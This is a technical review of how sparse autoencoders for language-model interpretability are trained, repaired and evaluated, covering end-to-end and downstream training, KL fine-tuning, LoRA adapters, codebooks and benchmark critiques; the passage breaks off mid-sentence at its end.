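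Braun and colleagues found two signs that this happens. First, although the end-to-end and local SAEs had the same loss gap, splicing in the end-to-end SAE moved the activations at every later layer much further from the original ones. Second, when they trained each kind of SAE with two different random seeds, the two end-to-end dictionaries contained quite different directions, whereas the local ones were similar. The seed also changed the sample of training text for every kind of SAE. The trade-off between L0 and loss was nearly the same for both seeds, so quite different sets of latents can preserve the predictions about equally well.

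Some of the distance at later layers comes from a difference in scale. Excluding the first token, the end-to-end SAEs' reconstructions were on average 67 per cent as long as the true activations at layer 2, 31 per cent at layer 6 and 15 per cent at layer 10. The local SAEs' reconstructions were at least 91 per cent as long.

GPT-2 rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each block processes it, an operation called layer normalisation. An end-to-end SAE can therefore make all its latents smaller, which reduces the L1 penalty, and layer normalisation will restore the length. However, the blocks add their updates to the shortened vector, so each update changes it proportionally more. If an activation is 100 long and the next update is 20 long, shortening the activation to 31 raises the update from a fifth of its length to nearly two thirds. Fewer updates follow layer 10, which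 may be why the shrinkage is greatest there.

The first token can also inflate the average error in this comparison. At layer 6 its activation has a length of about 3,000, and the end-to-end reconstruction is only 11 per cent as long, so the error is at least 2,670. Squaring that error and averaging over a passage of 1,024 tokens adds about 7,000 to the mean squared error per token. Two unrelated activations at this layer are typically about 82 apart, a squared distance of about 6,700. An average that includes the first token would therefore be about as large as the squared distance between unrelated activations, even if the SAE reconstructed every other token perfectly.

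Braun and colleagues checked the effect of scale by giving all the activations the same length before comparing them. The end-to-end SAE then did much better, but still worse than the other two. Scale also can't explain the difference between seeds, because that comparison uses cosine similarity, which ignores length. Changes in scale therefore explain part of the discrepancy, but the end-to-end reconstructions also point in different directions from the activations they replace.

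### Matching the later layers

The downstream term addresses the problem by also penalizing mismatches in later activations. In the example with $u$ and $v$, the residual stream would carry $(2, 0)$ to the next layer, where it would differ from $(1, 1)$ and raise the loss. Because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, most errors at the splice are still present one layer later. The downstream SAE can leave an error uncorrected only if later blocks remove it or it is small enough to add little to the loss.

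At layer 6, the downstream SAE's error in the later layers was almost the same as the local SAE's. The training loss includes those errors, so this isn't independent evidence that the model computes its output in the usual way. The test with two seeds is more informative, because the downstream SAEs learned similar directions both times even though the loss doesn't reward agreement between runs.

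The improvement came with little or no reduction in sparsity. The downstream SAEs had about the same trade-off between L0 and loss as the end-to-end ones, and at layers 2 and 6 they used fewer latents over the whole dataset.

But Braun and colleagues acknowledge that matching later activations may lead the SAE to learn features that matter less to the output, which end-to-end training was meant to avoid. The balance between matching the output and matching later activations depends on $\beta$, which they set to 2.5 for layers 2 and 6 and 0.05 for layer 10, without much tuning. The shrinkage also remained, with downstream reconstructions 56 per cent as long as the true activations at layer 6 and 32 per cent as long at layer 10. The later-layer error was as low as the local SAE's but not zero, so the spliced model may still compute differently from the original in ways that neither SAE reveals.

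### Goodhart's law

Researchers had used the loss gap to judge SAEs, and end-to-end training makes it, or something very close to it, the objective. Braun and colleagues raise the objection from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They reply that interpretability researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it is right to optimise proxies for how much performance is explained.

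The reply is convincing to the extent that reducing the loss gap is part of the goal, because an account of a model that doesn't reproduce its predictions is missing something. But the goal also includes describing how the model arrives at its predictions, and the alternative routes show that an SAE can reproduce the predictions well while describing the process badly. End-to-end training also removes a check that Bricken and colleagues valued, because a latent's effect on the output is no longer independent of how the SAE was trained. The case for output-trained SAEs therefore depends heavily on measures that aren't used in their training.

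The downstream SAEs scored at least as well on interpretability as the local ones. For about 200 latents per SAE, GPT-4 Turbo wrote an explanation of each latent from five passages that strongly activated it, and GPT-3.5 Turbo used the explanation to predict the latent's values on other strongly activating passages. At a similar L0, the average scores for these predictions were indistinguishable. At a similar loss gap, the downstream latents scored higher at layers 2 and 6 and about the same at layer 10. The downstream SAEs in the second comparison were also much sparser, so the loss function may not be the reason their latents were easier to explain.

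In a test on subject–verb agreement, no type of SAE was consistently best across layers and kinds of sentence. Braun and colleagues spliced each SAE into the model and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained, using 1,000 examples of each of four kinds of sentence. When a phrase separated the subject from the verb, as in "The secretary near the cars", the local, end-to-end and downstream SAEs at layer 6 preserved 93, 101 and 79 per cent of the preference at a similar L0. At layer 10 they preserved 78, 91 and 107 per cent.

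They also removed all but the most important latents at layer 6. The end-to-end SAE needed fewer latents to preserve most of the preference than the local and downstream SAEs, which both needed about the same number. The end-to-end SAE was also the type whose latents changed with the random seed.

### The effect of single latents

If output-trained SAEs find the features that matter most to the model, pushing an activation along one of their latents should change the model's predictions more than pushing it along a local latent. Lee and Heimersheim tested this at layer 6 with the SAEs that Braun and colleagues released. They chose SAEs with an L0 of about 30, picked latents that were alive but inactive in the passage, and added the directions of those latents, scaled to a range of lengths, to the true activations.

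The end-to-end latents had the least effect of the three types. Local latents had more effect than downstream ones when the push was small, but the difference shrank as the push grew. Lee and Heimersheim hadn't expected this. They suggest that end-to-end latents are more isotropic, as indicated by the lower similarity between neighbouring latents, so more of each latent's length falls in directions the model hardly uses. They think this may be an undesirable side effect of end-to-end training, but are less sure that it applies to downstream SAEs.

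They add that comparing SAEs at the same L0 may be unfair, because an output-trained SAE explains more of the model's performance at that L0. The shrinkage is another difficulty, because an end-to-end latent in the spliced model contributes to a vector about a third as long as the true activation, and layer normalisation then enlarges the whole vector. A contribution of a given length therefore changes that vector's direction about three times as much as it would change the original activation's. Adding latents to full-length activations may understate their influence in the spliced model.

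Lee and Heimersheim also extended the SAEs' error vectors beyond their natural length. For end-to-end and downstream SAEs, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50, then rose steeply. The errors of local SAEs behaved much more like a realistic perturbation of the same length. Training on the output had evidently moved the errors into directions the model tolerates, as intended, but the model tolerates them only up to a limited length.

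### Training the model with its dictionary

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) instead let the language model adapt by training it together with the dictionaries inserted into it. Each dictionary, called a codebook, typically contains 10,000 vectors called codes. The codebook replaces an activation with the sum of the $k$ codes with the highest cosine similarity to it. Each code is either on or off and can't vary in strength, so the bottleneck is tighter than an SAE's. The training loss is the next-token cross-entropy plus the squared distance between the activation and its replacement.

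The codebooks are applied to the outputs of attention heads or MLPs, so the residual stream remains intact. With eight active codes in every attention head of all 24 layers, a 410-million-parameter Pythia model had a loss of 2.74 nats on Wikipedia text, compared with 2.41 for the same model fine-tuned without codebooks. A fine-tuned Pythia with 160 million parameters had about the same loss as the codebook model, 2.72. With 64 active codes per head, the codebook model's loss fell to 2.55.

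To see how much of this depended on adapting the model, Tamkin and colleagues also froze it and trained only the codebooks, either on the model's output or on squared error alone. The table gives the percentage accuracy for codebooks on the attention heads. The artificial sequences come from a simple machine that moves between 100 states, and accuracy on them is the share of moves that the machine allows.

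| Training text | No codebooks | Model and codebooks trained | Codebooks only, on output | Codebooks only, on squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's stories, 1 layer | 59.3 | 57.9 | 47.1 | 51.7 |
| Artificial sequences, 4 layers | 96.8 | 96.4 | 58.5 | 43.4 |
| Wikipedia, 24 layers | 50.5 | 46.2 | 31.2 | 28.4 |

Freezing the model hurt performance far more than any choice of training loss. Among the frozen models, training on the model's output was better in two cases and worse in the one-layer model, where fewer errors can build up. Tamkin and colleagues didn't tune each variant carefully, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

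The numbers look better than those for SAEs spliced into many layers of a frozen model, but the two are measures of different things. The gap of 0.33 nats is the performance lost by making the model easier to read, whereas an SAE's loss gap reflects how inaccurately the SAE describes the existing model. The codebook model can be easier to read. In a version trained on the artificial sequences, with codebooks on the MLPs as well, codes that stood for single states identified them with 97 per cent precision on average, compared with 71 per cent for the best neurons. Someone willing to deploy the modified model could benefit from this directly, but anyone using it to learn how the original model works would first have to show that the two compute their answers in the same way.

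### Larger models

Braun and colleagues published full results only for GPT-2 small and a much smaller model. Later studies on newer models mostly use fully output-trained SAEs for comparison. Chen and colleagues gave end-to-end and local SAEs the same TopK activation function and the same number of active latents, so differences between the two cannot be due to the L1 penalty and the incentive it creates to shrink the reconstruction.

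*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) compares its own interpretability method with TopK SAEs trained only on KL divergence. These SAEs replace the activations on a stretch of tokens in the middle of a text. In one version, the loss covers the model's predictions on that same stretch, and in the other, it covers only the predictions on the tokens that follow. An SAE of the second kind can discard information that helps the model predict the middle stretch but that attention doesn't carry forward. Two SAEs trained on the model's output at the same layer can therefore keep different information, depending on which predictions the loss covers.

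Other researchers combine output training with squared error. According to *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), training on KL divergence alone tends to worsen reconstruction because several paths through the model can lead to the same predictions. The paper therefore keeps squared error in the loss and adds the KL term only for a brief final stage, which avoids most of the compute needed for full end-to-end training. *ScopeSAE* (2026) applies a similar two-stage procedure to the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, but updates only the decoder in the second stage. The encoder keeps selecting the latents it learned to select from squared error, and the output loss can change only what those latents write back into the model.

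## Short repairs after ordinary training

Training an SAE on the model's output for the whole run takes a lot of compute, so researchers have also looked for quick corrections to SAEs already trained on squared error. They first tried to correct shrinkage, in which an L1 penalty makes latents too weak.

### Undoing shrinkage

For *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey took their finished SAEs for Pythia-70M and trained them further without the sparsity penalty. Without it, the encoder has no incentive to keep latents inactive, and L0 rose steeply whenever they let the encoder change. They therefore froze the encoder, gave each latent $i$ an adjustable multiplier $s_i$, and trained only the multipliers and the decoder:

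$$\hat{x} = \sum_i s_i\,f_i(x)\,d_i + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The same latents are active on each token as before, but each can contribute more strongly or in a slightly different direction. The table gives the improvement averaged over the model's six layers. The perplexity gap is the increase in perplexity that splicing causes.

| What they trained | Reduction in squared error (%) | Reduction in perplexity gap (%) |
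|---|---|---|
| The original SAE, on its original loss | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Multipliers only | 6.0 | 15.6 |
| Multipliers and decoder | 8.8 | 24.1 |

At the first five layers, also training the decoder lengthened the reconstructions to 92–98 per cent of the true activations' length. The perplexity gap fell nearly three times as much as the squared error, so the errors removed were more harmful than average. The added length can't explain all of the improvement, because fine-tuning also helped at the last layer, where the reconstructions had barely shrunk. Perplexity there fell from 73 to 61, or 0.18 nats, as much as at any other layer.

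The gated SAEs that Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced in April 2024 instead prevent shrinkage during training, by selecting the active latents and estimating their values separately:

$$f(x) = \mathbf{1}\big[W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate}} > 0\big] \odot \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}\big).$$

The first factor is 1 for an active latent and 0 otherwise, and the sparsity penalty applies only to that factor's inputs. The two matrices share their directions and differ only in scale, which limits the number of extra parameters.

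On models with up to 7 billion parameters, gated SAEs had no systematic shrinkage. At many places in these models, they used half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs to recover the same amount of loss, even though the ordinary SAEs had 50 per cent more latents in total.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested how much of the gated SAE's improvement came from fixing shrinkage. They froze the directions of an ordinary SAE for a one-layer model and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent's value. This removed the shrinkage but gave only a small part of the improvement. The rest had to come from better encoder and decoder directions, so rescaling the latents afterwards can't undo all the harm done by the L1 penalty.

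### A short final stage on the output

TopK and JumpReLU SAEs largely avoid shrinkage, but replacing activations with their reconstructions still raises the loss. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), Adam Karvonen tested whether brief training on the model's output could reduce this increase.

1. Train the SAE on squared error for 475 million tokens.
2. For the last 25 million tokens, splice it into the language model and minimise

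$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{MSE} + \alpha\,\text{KL}\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL}},$$

3. recalculating $\alpha$ for every batch.

Here MSE is the squared error, which was 50 to 1,000 times as large as the KL divergence, depending on the model, the layer and the scale of the activations. If MSE is 200 and KL is 0.5, $\alpha$ is 400 and the total is ½(200 + 400 × 0.5) = 200, the same as the squared error alone. Any sparsity penalty therefore keeps its relative weight, and the settings from ordinary training still apply.

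The gradient has to treat $\alpha$ as a constant. Otherwise $\alpha\,\text{KL}$ would simply equal MSE, and the KL divergence would drop out. With $\alpha$ held constant, the gradient is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\nabla\text{MSE} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL}}\,\nabla\text{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{MSE}\;\nabla\big(\ln\text{MSE} + \ln\text{KL}\big).$$

A 1 per cent reduction in KL divergence therefore counts as much as a 1 per cent reduction in squared error, whatever their units.

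The final stage cut the loss gap by 20 to 50 per cent. On Pythia-160M, with 80 active latents, it did slightly better than training on both losses for all 500 million tokens, and took about half the time. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat the full training with 40, 80 and 160 active latents. It did worse with 20, where the loss was still falling when training ended. Karvonen suggests that very sparse SAEs may need more data or a different learning rate.

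The reduction in compute can be much larger than half. Karvonen gives the example of six SAEs at a model's middle layer. Training on KL divergence takes two forward passes and a backward pass, about four times the compute of one forward pass. Ordinary training can stop the forward pass at the middle layer, which halves its compute, and can use the same saved activations for all six SAEs. Training on KL divergence can therefore take up to 4 × 2 × 6 = 48 times as much compute as ordinary training, counting only the compute used to run the language model and not to update the SAEs.

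Karvonen's full training includes the squared error at the spliced layer itself, which both of Braun and colleagues' methods leave out, so the results don't show how the short repair compares with their SAEs. Keeping the squared error in the final stage doesn't seem to increase the loss, though. When Karvonen fine-tuned on KL divergence alone, the loss was virtually the same and the squared error was much worse.

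The comparison also put ordinary training at a disadvantage. Researchers usually shuffle the saved activations, which improves the SAE, but a KL loss needs whole passages in order. Karvonen used unshuffled passages for all the methods to treat them alike.

### Adapting the language model instead

Chen and colleagues left the SAE unchanged and adjusted the language model around it. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method of fine-tuning that freezes each weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

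$$W \;\rightarrow\; W + AB.$$

If $W$ has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it contains 4 million numbers. At rank 64, $A$ has 64 columns and $B$ has 64 rows, so together they contain only 256,000 numbers. Chen and colleagues trained these adapters to minimise the KL divergence between the original model and the adapted model with the SAE spliced in.

Training the adapters on 15 million tokens closed 30 to 55 per cent of the loss gap for Gemma Scope SAEs. The adapters helped more in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters. With these JumpReLU SAEs, Chen and colleagues adapted only the layers after the splice, because adapters before it could reduce the loss by activating more latents. They could adapt every layer with TopK SAEs, which activate a fixed number of latents.

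Training adapters was much faster than training an SAE end to end. On Gemma-2-2B, a TopK SAE with adapters reached a loss of 2.57 nats in 12 hours, while an end-to-end SAE took 243 hours. Adapters were also faster on the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, but the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss, 2.67 nats compared with 2.70. Chen and colleagues stopped training the end-to-end SAE after more than a week and hadn't tuned its learning rate, so it might have improved further.

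Adapters also reduced the compounding of errors across layers. With SAEs spliced into seven layers of Llama-3.1-8B at once, adapters lowered the loss from 7.83 to 2.78 nats. With three SAEs, they lowered it from 3.55 to 2.45 nats, which was less than the loss with a single SAE and no adapters.

The adapters reduced the loss on average but made it worse on 37 per cent of tokens. They did less to restore the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Gemma-2-2B answered 49.3 per cent of the questions correctly on its own, 44.2 per cent with the SAE, and 45.8 per cent with the SAE and adapters, so the adapters recovered less than a third of the lost accuracy.

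Adding adapters means that the researcher is interpreting a different model, and Chen and colleagues accept that this may rule out the method for some applications. They argue that splicing in an SAE already changes the model, and that their adapters bring it closer to the original. Braun and colleagues had found that a model spliced with an end-to-end SAE can reach the right output through unusual intermediate computations. Chen and colleagues checked for this problem and found that the activations after the splice were slightly closer to the original model's with the adapters than without them.

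This is a good reply for someone who wants to run the spliced model, for example to steer its behaviour by changing latents, but a weaker one for someone who wants to explain the original model. If only the layers after the splice change, the SAE's reconstruction error stays the same, so the latents account for no more of the activation than before. The later layers have only learned to compensate for the error. They might, for instance, estimate a missing feature from others that usually accompany it, which the original model doesn't need to do. Karvonen prefers to fine-tune the SAE for this reason. In his tests on Gemma-2-2B, this also gave a slightly lower loss than adapting every layer and a much lower loss than adapting only the layers after the SAE.

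### A single source of error?

Karvonen found that different repairs seemed to overlap. Besides fine-tuning the SAE, he tried placing a small correction after it, either a low-rank linear map or a small neural network. Each achieved about 60 per cent of the improvement from fine-tuning, but adding one to an SAE he had already fine-tuned gave almost no further benefit. A rank-2 adapter on the SAE's own weights achieved more than half of the improvement. He concluded that SAEs trained on squared error share a source of error that is easy to correct. Chen and colleagues' results also suggest a simple mechanism, since adapting only the first layer after the SAE gave 88 per cent of the improvement from adapting all the later layers.

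The overlap suggests that the methods share a limit on how much they can reduce the loss, but not necessarily that they fix the same defect. Suppose that an SAE's loss gap is 0.10 nats, of which 0.06 comes from information that the active latents don't carry. No correction after the SAE can restore that information, so every such method can recover at most 0.04 nats. Once one method has recovered that much, the others can't add anything, whether the 0.04 nats came from one defect or from twenty.

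A rank-2 update to the decoder can change the reconstruction along only two directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space. A rank-2 update to the encoder can adjust the latents' inputs using only two linear projections of the activation. Neither can correct general shrinkage, which would require stretching the reconstruction in every direction. The SAE in this test also used TopK, which doesn't need the L1 penalty that causes shrinkage.

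Karvonen didn't identify what the adapter had corrected. It may have been error along the direction of the massive activations, but the effect of that direction seems too small. When Delisle and Tan let that component bypass their SAE for Gemma-2-2B, the loss gap fell by only 4.7 per cent. The adapter's share, more than half of a 20 to 50 per cent reduction, would be at least 10 per cent. The two SAEs differ in design, so this comparison doesn't rule the direction out.

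After the repair, 50 to 80 per cent of the loss gap remains. If Karvonen is right that the correctable part is simple, most of the damage must come from something harder to fix. The most likely sources are features that the SAE hasn't learned or can't represent within its limit on active latents, and the nonlinear error that persists in wider SAEs. Researchers would then have to use more latents or a different kind of dictionary, or keep the error nodes in their circuits.

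However, neither study shows that the remaining gap can't be reduced further. Chen and colleagues' adapters were still improving after 15 million tokens, and higher-rank adapters gave lower losses. Karvonen's SAE with 20 active latents hadn't converged either.

### Learning the activation function

A 2026 method reduces the loss gap without using the model's output at all. Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, replace the SAE's fixed activation function with one that training can reshape. The function is a ratio of two polynomials, with any negative result set to zero:

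$$\sigma(h) = C_{\text{out}}\left[\frac{P(h/C_{\text{in}})}{Q(h/C_{\text{in}})}\right]_+.$$

All the latents share the same function, which has only 20 trainable parameters. Yin and colleagues copy the weights of an existing SAE, set the polynomials to imitate its activation function, and then train both the weights and the polynomials on squared error while keeping L0 at its original value. Training takes about 20 million tokens. The table gives their results for SAEs on the residual stream.

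| Model and original SAE | L0 | Reduction in squared error (%) | Loss gap before (nats) | Loss gap after (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, ReLU | 51 | 3 | 0.142 | 0.101 |
| GPT-2 small, TopK | 32 | 9 | 0.114 | 0.096 |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 501 | 75 | 0.114 | 0.018 |
| Pythia-160M, JumpReLU | 314 | 5 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| Pythia-160M, TopK | 640 | 13 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 1,272 | 69 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
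| Gemma-2-2B, JumpReLU | 712 | 1 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Gemma-2-2B, TopK | 640 | 5 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

The large improvements are all in ReLU SAEs. To check whether further training alone explained them, Yin and colleagues repeated the procedure on Pythia-160M with the activation function frozen. For a ReLU SAE with about 122 active latents, the loss gap fell from 0.404 to 0.358 nats with the frozen function and to 0.187 with the adjustable one. Training had changed the ReLU into a function with a smooth jump near zero, much like the threshold in JumpReLU. The method therefore mostly gives ReLU SAEs an advantage that JumpReLU and TopK SAEs already have.

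The ReLU SAE for GPT-2 small is one of Bloom's, and its result resembles Wright and Sharkey's. The squared error fell by 3 per cent and the loss gap by 29 per cent, although the training loss did not use the model's predictions. Evidently, some of the most harmful errors in ReLU SAEs can be found from the activations alone.

JumpReLU and TopK SAEs gained much less from this method, but Karvonen's final stage reduced the loss gap of TopK SAEs. The easily corrected error therefore probably has at least two parts. One comes from the ReLU function and the L1 penalty, and further training on squared error can remove much of it. The other remains in TopK SAEs and is easier to correct using the model's output. The two studies used different SAEs, and many of Yin and colleagues' SAEs had hundreds of active latents and little loss left to recover, so a direct test would have to apply both repairs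 to the same SAE.

### Use in later work

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, after the papers by Karvonen and by Chen and colleagues. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists JumpReLU, a quadratic penalty on L0, a penalty on latents that are active too often, and a Matryoshka loss, which trains the first part of the dictionary to work as a smaller SAE on its own. None of these uses the language model's predictions. The list doesn't show whether training also ended with a short stage on KL divergence.

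For each token, the SAE in *ScopeSAE* reconstructs the activation at whichever layer matters most to predicting the next token. With 64 active latents, splicing in these reconstructions lowered the loss by 0.20 nats, while an ordinary TopK SAE raised it by 0.10. The paper attributes the improvement to the choice of activations, and uses KL fine-tuning as a control experiment to argue that the SAE's design isn't responsible.

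A spliced model with a negative loss gap predicts differently from the original, so a negative gap isn't a more complete repair. *ScopeSAE* uses the actual next token to choose the layer, so the choice may contain information about that token, even though the activation itself depends only on the preceding text.

### SAEBench scores after fine-tuning

Karvonen also evaluated his fine-tuned SAEs with SAEBench, a set of tests of how useful an SAE's latents are. He took ReLU and TopK SAEs for Gemma-2-2B that the benchmark's developers had released, and fine-tuned them on 15 million tokens.

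The ReLU SAEs improved substantially at identifying known concepts with single latents. They also improved on RAVEL, which tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about something, such as a city's country, without altering related facts. But they got worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. The TopK SAEs changed less, improving at removing correlations but getting worse on RAVEL. Karvonen suggests that ReLU SAEs had more room to improve because of their shrinkage and poor reconstructions, but this doesn't explain why some of their scores fell.

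The SAEs he trained on both losses from the start had about the same loss gap as the fine-tuned ones but notably lower scores on several tests, including RAVEL and the removal of correlations. He suspected that the cause was the unshuffled text, in which neighbouring tokens resemble one another, and thought much larger batches might help. When he fine-tuned TopK SAEs with batches of 32 passages instead of 2, the scores hardly changed. He didn't repeat this test for full training.

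Chen and colleagues' adapters modestly improved results on some of the same tests, even though the SAE hadn't changed. The best score for removing correlations rose from 0.448 to 0.526, but most of this gain came from the setting that removes 100 latents. At the six other settings, the scores with and without adapters differed by less than 0.02. Ratings of how easily a language model could explain the latents were 0.830 with the adapters and 0.832 without.

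## Whether a smaller loss gap means better features

Fine-tuning an SAE on KL divergence shrinks its loss gap, but in Karvonen's tests it improved some scores for how useful individual latents are and worsened others. Researchers disagree about which evidence should count when the loss gap and these scores conflict.

### Three positions

Braun and colleagues judge an explanation by how much of the network's performance it preserves. Gurnee prefers KL divergence, a stricter version of the same standard.

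A critic in the comments on *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* defended this position by arguing that a network is too small to contain a separate algorithm for each of a million narrow tasks. It must therefore reuse general algorithms, the critic argued, so one set of latents should work for all kinds of text. The critic called good reconstruction a minimum requirement and wouldn't have trusted predictions about new situations based on that alone.

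The commenter who replied was thinking of narrow tasks and lie detection, and thought the loss gap mattered only to someone who wants an interpretable substitute that performs as well as the model on everything.

Others treat squared error and the loss gap as stand-ins for what researchers want. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) call the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs, and propose judging them by properties that practitioners care about. In March 2025, Lewis Smith and others at Google DeepMind reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and said their team would give SAE research lower priority (cited in Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*). In an online exchange about using applications to validate interpretability, Marks and another contributor agreed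 that SAEs are unsupervised techniques like clustering and are unlikely to reveal the "true" directions a model uses.

Some of this disagreement arises because researchers with different purposes could accept the same measurements and still set different standards for the loss gap. A researcher who wants to rule out deception anywhere in a model has to account for everything, because the part an SAE omits may contain it, whereas removing gender from a classifier only requires finding the latents that carry gender.

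Other parts of the dispute are questions of fact. One is whether a large model runs on general algorithms or on a huge number of simple heuristics, though the commenter who favoured heuristics admitted that neither side could prove its case. Another, which is easier to test, is whether SAEs with smaller errors have latents that are closer to the true features or more useful.

### One reconstruction, many dictionaries

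The loss gap depends only on the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and different latents can add up to the same $\hat{x}$. Suppose the activation for the word "snake" is $s + k$, where $s$ is a direction shared by all words that start with S and $k$ is a direction specific to snakes. One SAE has separate latents for $s$ and $k$, and activates both. A second SAE also has a latent for $s$, but on "snake" it instead activates a single latent for the combined direction $s + k$.

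Both SAEs reconstruct the activation exactly, so their squared error, loss gap and KL divergence are all zero. The sparsity penalty favours the second SAE because it needs one active latent instead of two. But anyone who used the second SAE's first latent to find words that start with S would miss "snake", which is an example of feature absorption. Karvonen and colleagues describe a similar latent that might respond to 95 per cent of words starting with S and fail on an arbitrary 5 per cent.

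A perfect splice is therefore compatible with misleading latents. What remains to be tested is how often the two occur together in practice.

### Features known in advance

Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with the correct number of latents and the correct L0, and looked for the latent closest to each true feature.

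When all the features were equally common, three of the SAE designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. One of them was BatchTopK, which keeps the largest latent values across a batch of tokens instead of for each token separately. Only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. The ordinary TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of the features.

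In a more realistic version, the most common features were active on one sample in 16 and the rarest on one in about 300,000. All four designs had about the same squared error, explaining about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 per cent.

An SAE can do so well with so few features because some features occur much more often than others. In this distribution, the most common 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all feature activity. An SAE that learns only those features can explain most of the variance, and each rare feature it misses adds very little to the average error.

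These activations are probably more crowded than a language model's. They have one active feature for every five dimensions, whereas the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B mostly used 160 active latents for 2,304 dimensions, or one for every 14. Crowding makes it harder to tell which features are active. The features are also independent of one another, unlike real features.

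The researchers therefore repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark with correlated features. The last column gives the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent.

| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained (%) | Similarity to true features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 100 | 94.7 | 0.83 |
| TopK | 20 | 89.7 | 0.64 |
| BatchTopK | 100 | 89.1 | 0.49 |
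| JumpReLU | 100 | 88.9 | 0.50 |
| JumpReLU | 20 | 84.4 | 0.44 |
| Matryoshka | 100 | 84.0 | 0.38 |
| BatchTopK | 20 | 79.9 | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 20 | 77.3 | 0.31 |

Korznikov and colleagues take these results as confirmation that an SAE can reconstruct well and still miss the true features. The absolute scores support this, since explaining 80 per cent of the variance came with a similarity of only 0.32. But the eight SAEs rank in almost the same order on both measures, with only one neighbouring pair swapped. On this benchmark, lower squared error usually meant better features, but not necessarily good ones. Neither synthetic test runs the reconstructions through a language model, so the tests are evidence about the loss gap only to the extent that the gap follows squared error.

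### Partly random autoencoders

Nobody has a list of the true features in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with versions that could learn less. One version keeps the decoder's directions fixed at random values, and another keeps the encoder's directions fixed. A third trains the decoder's directions but keeps each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above. If the usual tests detect real features, the fully trained SAE should easily beat all three.

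The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The probing score measures how accurately a single latent identifies a concept such as a profession or a language. The editing score comes from RAVEL, which tests whether edits can change one fact at a time.

| SAE | Variance explained (%) | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
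| Fully trained | 85.2 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 78.5 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 57.0 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 47.5 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The SAE with a decoder near its random start also had latents that a language model could explain about as well, with a score of 0.88 compared with 0.90. Splicing in its reconstructions gave cross-entropy and KL divergence close to those of a fully trained ReLU SAE, and sometimes better. So a loss gap as small as an ordinary ReLU SAE's doesn't show that the decoder has found the model's own directions.

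The results are less damaging to SAEs than they first appear. The paper's summary compares the trained SAE with whichever restricted version did best on each test, and no single version matched it on all of them. The restricted decoder is also far from random. Let $r$ be a latent's starting direction and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it. Training can reach

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u.$$

In 2,304 dimensions, a true feature is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to $r$, so the latent can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature, compared with the 0.02 or so typical of two random directions. The researchers correctly calculate that a true feature has almost no chance of lying within the permitted range of any latent, but a latent can still learn a good deal about a feature outside that range, and its encoder is also free to learn.

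Some of the tests also leave little room to separate good SAEs from bad ones. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a single entry of the residual stream at this layer scores 0.65 on probing, so full training adds only about 0.07. The editing score averages two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts unchanged. An edit that does nothing would get 0 on the first and 1 on the second, or 0.5 overall. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53, whether fully trained or not. Perhaps none of them could edit facts at those layers, in which case their similar scores are weak evidence that their features are equally good.

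The fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 of Korznikov and colleagues' main comparisons, which span different models, layers and designs. It did significantly better on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. With three runs each, the remaining comparisons don't show that the versions are equal. The researchers say they are criticizing the tests, not SAEs as such, and recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design also report results for these restricted versions.

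### A supervised dictionary for one task

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) built the dictionary an SAE should find for a task that researchers already understood. In this task, GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had identified the attention heads responsible and three attributes they use: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of the two comes first.

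For each value of each attribute, the researchers calculated a direction by averaging activations:

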